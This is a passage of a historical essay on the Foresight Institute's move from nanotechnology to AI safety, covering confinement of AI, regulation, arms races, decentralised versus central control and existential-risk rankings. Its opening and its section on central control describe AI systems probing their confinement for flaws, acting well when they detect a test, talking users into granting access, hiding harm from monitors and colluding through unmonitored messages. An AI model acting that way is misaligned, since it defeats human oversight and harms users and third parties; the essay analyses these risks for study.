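However, a capable AI might reason about its safeguards, which a replicator does not do. A replicator stops when it runs out of its vitamin, but an AI could search for a flaw in the system that confines it, or behave well because it has recognised a test. Peterson and colleagues expected attack software that could discover new flaws while in contact with its target, probably before AGI. They noted that even the security proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware matches a mathematical model of it.

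An AI might also persuade its user to give it more access. Capability systems let people pass on the access they hold, so an AI that talks its user into handing over a tax return has not broken the system's rules. Peterson and colleagues therefore count limits on access as only one of six ways to keep an agent's decisions in line with its user's wishes. The user can also choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the results. They argue that each method can make up for weaknesses in the others. This is sensible, but a deceptive AI could undermine several methods at once by seeming trustworthy when the user chooses it and hiding harm from the people monitoring it.

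## Which views on regulation and power carried over to AI?

Some of the institute's political ideas covered AI from the start. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed one way for democracies to handle the dangers of both nanotechnology and AI. The 1999 guidelines applied much of this approach to nanotechnology alone. Participants in the AGI meetings of 2017 to 2019 returned to the same problems for AI. They kept most of the earlier reasons for distrusting bans but came to a different view of who should hold the power that a new technology brings.

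### Writing the rules early

The *Foresight Guidelines* argued that developers of nanotechnology should adopt their own controls before officials imposed "reflexive, or poorly informed" ones. They also proposed limiting access to the most advanced forms of the technology to those willing to regulate themselves.

Duettmann and colleagues expected private rules to come first for AI as well. Their 2018 report on great powers described how researchers and companies could agree on informal safety norms and shun anyone who broke them. Governments could later enforce the norms by law. Respected researchers could add pressure by refusing to join a reckless company. Starting with private actors was practical because Duettmann and colleagues expected Congress, the White House and the courts to largely ignore AGI in the near future.

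Duettmann and colleagues trusted such norms less than the nanotechnology guidelines' drafters had in 1999. People follow social norms fairly well when little is at stake, and they can correct a bad norm after something goes wrong. A first mistake with AGI might leave no chance for correction, so Duettmann and colleagues doubted that social pressure would be enough. They also wanted plans in place five to ten years before any struggle for power over AGI. This is sensible but hard to do, because nobody knows when such a struggle would begin. The nanotechnology guidelines had the same timing problem.

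### Bans and races

In 1986 Drexler thought that a country that gave up nanotechnology and AI while others continued would disarm itself. He saw a better case for giving up nuclear weapons, because an enemy can use them to destroy a city but not to occupy it, so a disarmed population could still resist. He thought resistance would not work against a state with assemblers or advanced AI.

Drexler expected a worldwide ban to fail too. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Each step brings medical, military or commercial benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to stop. Inspectors could not find microscopic machines or rule out a breakthrough by "some hacker in a basement".

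The Foresight Guidelines make a similar argument about a ban that 99.99% of developers obey. But they also note that moral repugnance may have limited the use of biological weapons, which are fairly easy to make. If so, a norm can do some good even when nobody can verify compliance, a possibility Drexler's argument leaves out.

In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues compared a race to AGI with two earlier races and concluded that it might be harder to manage than either.

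| | Nuclear weapons | Space | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Military power, but using the weapons would be catastrophic | National pride and military advantage | Profit as well as power |
| Who can compete | Governments, because of the cost | At first only governments | Possibly small groups too |
| Monitoring | Distinctive materials and sites that satellites can see | Launch sites that satellites can see | Hard to tell dangerous work from civilian work |

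Cost affects cooperation as well as competition. The International Space Station attracted partners because countries working together could outspend those that stayed out. A small group that could build AGI alone would have much less reason to join a similar partnership.

Some parts of the comparison have held up better than others. Companies now train the most powerful models in huge data centres, which are easier to find than a hacker's basement. However, anyone who obtains a finished model can run it on far less equipment. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of monitoring training than use.

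Duettmann and colleagues also feared that a government might attack whoever was closest to building AGI. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's AGI would reduce its security by 100 units and that a war to prevent it would reduce its security by 40. If it were sure that the war would work, it would gain by attacking once it thought the rival more than 40% likely to build AGI. The rival could promise that its AI was safe and would benefit everyone, but it could not easily prove this, and the two governments might disagree about what counted as a benefit. Drexler had made the same argument in 1986, when he warned that Soviet leaders might respond to a secret Western programme by attacking while they still could.

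Rumours make this worse. The 2018 authors noted that experts can win attention by sensationalising translations of the other side's plans, and that exaggerated claims in each country then encourage more in the other. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors expected the race to intensify, particularly between the United States and China.

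Companies race for profit, so the 2019 participants discussed making it less profitable to win. Under a "windfall clause", a company would commit in advance to sharing any profits above some very high level. It would then gain less from beating its competitors by a few months. Another proposal was a publicly funded AI research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and devoted to health. This resembles Drexler's 1986 suggestion that East and West develop dangerous technologies together. He pointed out that verifying an arms control agreement would require almost as much contact between laboratories as working together would.

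The institute's AI reports are more open to international agreements than the guidelines were. Duettmann and colleagues cited the campaign against autonomous weapons as a model for keeping AI from terrorists and criminals. They also described a treaty proposed by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018). Under it, leading industrial countries would cooperate through the United Nations, and a global task force would enforce safety rules on AGI research. Yampolskiy also co-wrote the institute's report. But the report quotes Duettmann's earlier warning that such bodies often cannot enforce their decisions.

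Duettmann and colleagues wanted coordination mainly to allow more time for safety research. A delay that all the leading developers observe does not put the compliant ones at a disadvantage, and even a temporary delay can be useful. Drexler had allowed for such a delay in 1986 by endorsing "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until defences were ready.

### Active shields

Drexler's main alternative to a ban was to build the defence first. He proposed an "active shield", an automated system that would search for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He chose the name to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which an organised attacker would eventually get through.

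Engineers would develop shields in sealed laboratories with a work space no wider than a human hair. If anything broke through the walls, a charge would heat the laboratory until everything inside melted. People and automated design systems would repeatedly pit attacking machines against defending ones. If the design systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a year of this would equal a million years of ordinary engineering.

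Drexler also wanted shields that threatened nobody. He imagined a space defence that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and could not identify who had launched them. Its builders could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general would command it from day to day.

He gave general reasons to think that defence could win. Defenders can prepare their positions, store supplies and call on allies, and an immune system can mobilise a whole body against one germ, though he admitted that biological defences often fail. He extended the argument to AI, reasoning that if institutions can control other institutions, AI systems can probably control other AI systems.

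Drexler's optimism also depended on the first power with assemblers, which he hoped would be an alliance of democracies, gaining an overwhelming lead and stopping its opponents from catching up, as he expected it would. Its shields would then have to withstand only what an attacker could gather in secret. He doubted that a balance of power would hold, because a country that fell a single day behind might lose everything. If several powers have the technology, a shield may have to withstand an attack backed by half a continent, and Drexler did not claim to know how that would end.

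*The Superswarm Option*, published by Nanotechnology Now in 2004, shared Joy's view that the shield itself was dangerous. It called active shields "seemingly suicidal" and offered an alternative, which it admitted was "in its own way, insane".

A shield also has to watch for threats everywhere. In 1986 Drexler rejected universal policing as about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop, but a shield that can find a hidden replicator can probably also find a hidden printing press. Lewis quotes Drexler's later prediction that technology would make terrorism easy to suppress, and his warning that the "great struggle will be to keep this power from suppressing too much more."

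By 2009 the institute was exploring an open-source sensing project in which many people, rather than a central authority, would run sensors for security and pollution. The same hope appears in its work on AI. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that security systems could one day be "both benign and effective". The 2019 participants discussed decentralised, encrypted monitoring to prevent violence. A sensor might report that it had detected a banned weapon without revealing anything else about the people in the building. But somebody would still decide what to ban, and a government that controlled the list could add political leaflets to it.

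### Many intelligences or one?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a draft book at the 2019 meeting and published it in 2022 as *Gaming the Future*. They wanted defence and decision-making spread among many people and AI systems. This was a large change from 1986, when Drexler wanted one alliance to take a decisive lead.

According to Duettmann's summary, the three argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it solves problems that no individual could. In their view, nobody gave it a goal, but it moves roughly in directions that people want because people mostly choose whom to deal with and on what terms. For example, if a company values a piece of work at 100 units and a contractor can do it at a cost of 40, both gain at a price of 60. They thought AI systems with varied goals could join these exchanges as buyers, sellers and partners, so people would not need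 to settle the very hard question of which values to give a single all-powerful machine.

The plan depends on the exchanges being voluntary. An AI that can break into a bank account doesn't need to bargain with the account's owner, so the plan puts computer security first.

They opposed a single controlling system partly because, if one country seemed about to win permanent control, its rivals might strike first and cause a nuclear winter. They therefore favoured specialised AI controlled by many parties, and looked to older ways of dividing power, such as the American constitution and mutual defence pacts.

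Drexler reached a similar conclusion by another route when he proposed many limited AI services instead of a single agent. In a 2018 talk and a 2019 report, both titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people had imagined advanced AI as an agent with goals because humans were the only intelligent systems they knew, whereas real AI comes out of research and development and does particular jobs with limited time and resources.

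Drexler separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because it can learn, and an expert because he can already solve hard problems. A developer could use a powerful learning method to produce many experts, each with a limited job, without producing one machine that does everything. For important decisions, a planning service would offer leaders several options and show the trade-offs. Drexler expected leaders to prefer this because they would not want to hand over their power.

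Some services would still be agents, such as self-driving cars. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann also prepared for a world in which other services became agents, whether or not anyone wanted them to. Their caution seems wise, because customers who have to approve every step will often pay for a system that acts without their approval.

Drexler's proposal closely resembles his earlier move from free replicators to fixed factories. Both times he started with a feared machine that contained everything it needed to act alone, then divided its work among specialised parts that act only when instructed. He did not make this comparison in the talk, although he mentioned advanced manufacturing as something AI might bring. A connection is plausible because he came up with both ideas, but the resemblance alone does not prove it. The two plans also share a weakness, since an owner can use either a factory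 or a set of services to do harm. Drexler said he worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting for itself.

### The case for central control

More developers mean more chances of a disaster. A 2017 survey cited by Duettmann and colleagues identified 45 projects trying to build AGI. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>45</sup> ≈ 0.36.

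A single project would be safer even if its own risk were 30%. Its developers would also have no competitor tempting them to skip tests.

Voluntary exchange does not protect outsiders, because two AI systems may both gain from a deal to cheat a third party. They may also arrange it through messages that nobody is monitoring, like those OpenAI's agents sent during the attack on Hugging Face.

People might also lose influence without anyone attacking them. If AI systems accounted for 10% of economic activity and that part doubled every two years while the human part stayed the same, the human share would fall from 90% to about 22% in ten years, although nobody would have become poorer. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson led a session on such worries. Participants asked whether competition over many generations might destroy consciousness if conscious minds were less efficient. Ten years earlier,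 Lewis had asked whether people could go on owning AI systems millions of times more intelligent than themselves.

For reasons like these, some researchers want much stronger central control or no race at all. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology let small groups cause mass destruction, civilisation might need global government and very intrusive policing to survive. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

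Defenders of decentralisation can reply that the calculation treats every failure as final. If the other developers could contain nine failures out of ten, the combined risk from 45 projects would fall from 36% to about 4.4%, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. With one controlling system, nobody would be left to contain a failure or to resist if its owners became tyrants. Drexler added that an AI trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the Chinese government at the first attempt, without knowing the strength of the surveillance and AI it faced. He thought an intelligent system would not recommend such a plan.

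These replies work best against a sudden takeover by one system. They work less well against collusion, since the systems meant to contain a failure might collude, and least well against a slow loss of human influence. Hanson's session did consider insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. Insurers could own shares in AI companies so that they could pay workers when the time came. But a local insurer might own shares in the wrong companies, and would then need others to cover its losses. People would also need courts willing and able to enforce their claims against whoever had become rich.

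### The cost of waiting

The nanotechnology guidelines treated delay as a danger in itself. They expressed hope that the technology would relieve poverty for four-fifths of humanity and reduce conflicts over resources. Drexler had written in 1986 that regulators might neglect the harm from delay because they get more blame for one death from a new drug than for a thousand deaths from the lack of a drug.

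The institute's AI work contains similar hopes, but its participants also saw the benefits as a way to encourage cooperation. In 2019 they treated farming, manufacturing and medicine as areas where competitors could cooperate, partly because the work needs more data than one company has. Drexler wanted to promise everyone enough that no powerful group would have a reason to resist. He imagined poor families in rural Africa with their own access to orbit, while billionaires stayed ahead by building starships.

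The institute's Existential Hope programme developed from the same wish for attractive goals. In 2019 it was a plan for a 100-page introduction to the future for ambitious students. The institute thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had focused attention on risk, and that many young people could see what was wrong with the world but had nothing to work towards. The plan included chapters on nanotechnology, biotechnology, intelligence and space, and a map of careers and organisations to join.

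A hopeful picture can help recruit people, but it does not show how fast they should go. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to a million deaths that new medicines could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. AI's benefits are therefore a weak argument against a delay that makes it safer. The institute's older objection, that a delay might only let someone less careful take the lead, is stronger.

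### What did not carry over

The institute does not seem to have written an AI counterpart to its 1999 guidelines. The 2017 AGI meeting was not meant to produce one, since its main purpose, according to Duettmann, was to open a dialogue rather than reach consensus. The later reports recommend projects and research. The closest they come to a design rule is on security, where the 2019 participants wanted developers to build in narrow permissions from the start. By then several companies had published their own principles, and the institute had already seen little demand for its nanotechnology rules.

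The institute also gave up the idea of restricting the tools. The guidelines were meant to keep the means of developing nanotechnology in responsible hands, but the institute now wants ordinary people to be able to run AI computing clusters at home. The old distinction between products and tools is harder to apply to AI, because a person who downloads a model to use it can also retrain it. The institute could still have kept to the earlier principle by supporting access to AI only through supervised services, but it had come to fear control by a few powerful owners at least as much as careless use by many people.

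## Is the institute's path good evidence of a wider change?

Around 2000, people who worried about human extinction often put nanotechnology at or near the top of their lists of risks. Many of them now put AI there. The Foresight Institute looks like a convenient example of this change, since it started with nanotechnology and now spends more on AI.

An organisation's path is good evidence of a wider change if the organisation resembles others in its field, changes at about the same time, and decides independently of them. The Foresight Institute meets each of these conditions poorly. But it had stronger reasons than most to stay with nanotechnology, so its turn to AI is still some evidence of a wider change.

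### Nanotechnology in lists of extinction risks

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "existential risk". The critique *Calamity Theory* calls the essay foundational but objects that its definition is too narrow, because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering if humanity could recover from them.

Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and listed its possible causes in rough order of probability. The first six were:

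1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation, if people are living in one
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology, or gray goo

Asteroids and comets came tenth. Bostrom offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

Bostrom put misuse of nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a defence against it, and that regulators would struggle to find the builders. Citing the paper Gubrud had presented at the institute's 1997 conference, he added that countries might start an arms race even if defences came first. He argued that other countries might have to use force against a state that refused to regulate assemblers.

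Bostrom ranked gray goo lower because engineers could prevent accidents, and he cited the Foresight Guidelines on how to do so. But he warned that armies might use the technology in ways that carried a serious risk of accidents, as they had with nuclear weapons.

His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Fourth place slightly understates his worry about AI, because he also discussed flawed superintelligence among the futures in which some form of advanced civilisation survives but loses most of its potential.

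Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI still tied as the most likely causes of human extinction by 2100 in an informal survey of participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk* still names molecular nanotechnology, along with biotechnology and machine intelligence, as a source of significant risk.

By 2020 the order had changed. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the greatest danger of the next hundred years and engineered pandemics as the next greatest he named. His table has no separate line for nanotechnology. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reviews the research of the institute where Bostrom and Ord both worked. It has sections on biological risk, AI risk and AI governance but none on nanotechnology.

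The wider change seems real, and it included a loss of interest in nanotechnology as well as growing concern about AI. Concern about AI could lower nanotechnology's ranking by itself. If experts always put the risk from nanotechnology at 5% and raised their estimate for AI from 3% to 10%, nanotechnology would fall from first place to second. But that would not explain why it almost disappeared from the lists. Umbrello (2019), in *Steps to Designing AI-Empowered Nanotechnology*, wrote that scholarship on molecular manufacturing had "nearly ceased in the last decade". Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, complained that older, speculative papers still dominated the literature.

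### What became of the other groups

| Organisation | First main subject | Turn to AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 1986 | Molecular nanotechnology | AGI meetings from 2017, safety grants from 2023 | Works on both |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | Molecular nanotechnology | No sign of one | Income of $2,194 in 2013 |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | AI | Began with AI | Became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 |
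| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2002 | Molecular nanotechnology | No sign of one | Its director left; its research director was still in place in 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Human enhancement | From 2011 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | Many causes | Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute from 2017 | Now Coefficient Giving |

The two groups most like the Foresight Institute did not follow it into AI. In January 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced that Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had founded it the month before. They wanted molecular nanotechnology to be widely used for good purposes and administered well enough to limit malicious uses. Treder ran the centre for six years, according to *Opening Remarks* (2010) from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). By then he was only an adviser to the centre. In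 *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes recalls persuading him to work full-time as the IEET's managing director.

Phoenix was still the centre's research director in August 2014, according to notes by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew (*A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014). He had changed his mind about how to develop nanotechnology, and now thought that hobbyists and academics working in the open would be safer than a secret government project, because progress would be slower and no country would be likely to gain a large lead. His greatest worry was still that a country could use the technology to make new weapons extremely quickly.

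The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which co-hosted the Monterey workshop with the Foresight Institute, had $14,028 in assets in 2013. It received $2,194 that year, while the Foresight Institute received about 370 times as much.

Only one of these three nanotechnology groups turned to AI, though someone who looked only at organisations active today might conclude that such groups generally did. Part of the wider change probably came from nanotechnology groups running short of people or money while newer groups formed around AI.

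The newer groups do not fit the Foresight Institute's pattern either. The Singularity Institute had no nanotechnology programme to leave. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, did change his view of AI, going from excitement to terror according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

The Future of Humanity Institute spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that might improve thinking. Nanotechnology was one of several dangers its researchers considered, and Bostrom included it in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to Sandberg, the work on cognitive enhancement began to wind down around 2010, when its likely effects over the coming years seemed minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. Human enhancement was therefore the largest subject the institute gave up for AI.

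### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy is a more useful comparison, because it investigated many possible causes before deciding which to fund and published its reasons. Its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) briefly reviews the technology that Drexler had called molecular manufacturing. The reviewers worried less about gray goo than about cheap, rapid production of weapons, including drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium.

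They found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerously powerful form of it might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. Those interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

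Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". It thought policy research might be better left until experts agreed more about whether the technology was feasible. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making it safer, whereas groups concerned with AI had already published several for their field. A donor who feared nanotechnology would have had trouble finding safety research to fund.

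This is a good reason to work on AI first, but it is little evidence of how dangerous nanotechnology would be if somebody developed it. Open Philanthropy also did not drop the subject at once, and recorded another conversation about it with Drexler and Marblestone in September 2016 (Open Philanthropy, 2016).

Open Philanthropy later became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. In 2014, Phoenix estimated that the world spent about $1 million a year on atomically precise manufacturing, excluding any secret projects. The 2018 grant alone would have covered that spending for more than thirteen years.

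### Did the Foresight Institute lead or follow?

The Foresight Institute followed others into AI safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and Sandberg dates its turn towards the subject from then. It hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The Foresight Institute held its first AGI meeting in August 2017, more than six years after the Oxford conference.

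The Foresight Institute's AI safety grants programme came later still, starting eight years after the Future of Life Institute made its first such grants in 2015. Using the Foresight Institute to date the wider change would therefore put it several years too late.

The institute was earlier to AGI as a technology, since its January 2010 conference came a year before the Oxford one.

The institute took up existential risk even earlier. Bostrom presented a first version of his 2002 paper at its Senior Associates gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, Bostrom described the written version as an expansion of that talk and suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper. The ranking that put nanotechnology first therefore came partly from discussions at the institute, and nanotechnology's high place may reflect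 that audience as well as wider opinion.

### Shared people and donors

Independence matters because several organisations that copy one another provide little more evidence than one. Suppose that an organisation is three times as likely to turn to AI if informed people generally have come to fear AI more than if they have not. Five organisations that decide independently would multiply the odds of a general change by

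3<sup>5</sup> = 243.

If one decided for itself and the other four simply copied it, all five together would multiply the odds by only three.

The organisations in the table were far from independent of one another. Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Drexler all belonged to the Extropians, an online community from the 1990s that hoped to extend human life and abilities. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Joy, Treder and Pat Parker, who had helped draft the nanotechnology guidelines in Monterey.

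Drexler later worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Ough calls him an early hire but gives no date. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Drexler at a seminar with Bostrom in May 2012. Open Philanthropy's *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor, Oxford Martin Programme* (2015) lists him as a visitor at another Oxford research programme in January 2015, and by September 2016 he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. In 2018 Drexler said he worked across the hall from Bostrom and had given his talk on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind.

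Open Philanthropy also had close links with the people it was assessing. GiveWell (2014) lists Nick Beckstead, who interviewed Moriarty for the nanotechnology investigation, as both an Open Philanthropy analyst and a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Two of the review's main sources, Drexler and Phoenix, had each co-founded a nanotechnology group. The review was therefore not an outside judgement, though it could still be right, and few other people knew the subject.

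The Future of Life Institute funded both the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Foresight Institute. Researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million from the funder's 2015 round of grants. The Foresight Institute received support mainly for the Existential Hope programme. The phrase "existential hope" had already appeared in the title of a 2015 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord at the Oxford institute.

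Another idea that seems to have travelled in both directions is "differential technological development", which Bostrom proposed in the paper that grew out of his Foresight talk. One of his main examples was preparing defences against hostile replicators before many countries could build such replicators. Two decades later, the Foresight Institute was asking applicants for its AI safety grants to consider the same principle.

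These links make copying possible but do not prove it. Several organisations could have turned to AI independently because they had all seen the same technical progress. Ough connects the Oxford researchers' growing interest to the machine learning advances of the early 2010s.

Sandberg puts more weight on Bostrom's argument. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own. This explanation fits the dates better, because deep learning did not attract wide attention until 2012. By 2017 the Foresight Institute had both the technical progress and Bostrom's book to respond to. People from Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also attended its first AGI meeting, so their influence is hard to separate from the effect of news of AI progress.

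Fashion may also have influenced all these organisations. In 2002 Bostrom warned that people may overestimate dangers that make good stories, because films and novels make those dangers feel familiar. Gray goo and hostile machines are both dangers of this kind. If attention moved from one to the other partly because the new danger made a good story, agreement among these organisations would be weaker evidence about the dangers themselves.

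### Reasons to stay with nanotechnology

The best reason to treat the Foresight Institute's path as evidence of a wider change is that the institute had been so committed to nanotechnology. Its founders had named the field's central machine, its best-known prizes rewarded progress in nanotechnology, and some of its donors had restricted their gifts to those prizes. A new organisation gives up nothing by choosing AI, but for an institute with this history to put most of its grant money there, the attraction of AI must have been fairly strong.

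The argument is less convincing because the institute kept its nanotechnology programmes. Outsiders also continued to associate it with the field. In 2019, two years after the first AGI meeting, Umbrello advised policymakers interested in molecular manufacturing to look at the institute's work on using AI to design nanoscale structures. The institute's path is therefore much better evidence that AI became more important than that nanotechnology became less important. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing's loss of almost all its income by 2013 is better evidence of nanotechnology's decline.

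The Foresight Institute's small size also makes its path weaker evidence of a wider change. One large gift or a new chief executive could change its priorities in a way they could not at a big university or government agency. Donors restricted much of the AI safety money to that purpose, so the institute's spending may reflect the donors' opinions more than those of its nanotechnologists.

Drexler's own career avoids some of these problems. He had more of his reputation at stake in nanotechnology than anyone, and he spent years writing about AI. But he too stayed interested in nanotechnology, and his later work on AI partly returned to a subject he had covered in *Engines of Creation*.

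### What historians have written

Historians have paid more attention to the institute's work on nanotechnology than to its work on AI. In *The Visioneers* (2013), W. Patrick McCray covers Drexler's early campaign for nanotechnology alongside the physicist Gerard O'Neill's campaign for space colonies. McCray defines a "visioneer" as someone who combines a grand vision of the future with engineering studies and skilful publicity. By this account, the institute is part of the history of optimism about technology at least as much as the history of fear about it.

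*CNS Synthesis Report on IRG 1* (McCray, Mody and colleagues, 2016) summarised nearly eleven years of research on the origins, institutions and community of nanotechnology. It was finished in July 2016, a year before the first AGI meeting, so it could not have covered what followed. Ough recommends Elise Bohan's doctoral thesis as a source on the wider movement around the Extropians.

No scholarly study of the institute's turn to AI seems to exist. Participants have written much of the history of existential risk research, and Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Historians could learn who persuaded whom from letters between these organisations and their donors, but the organisations would have to open their files.
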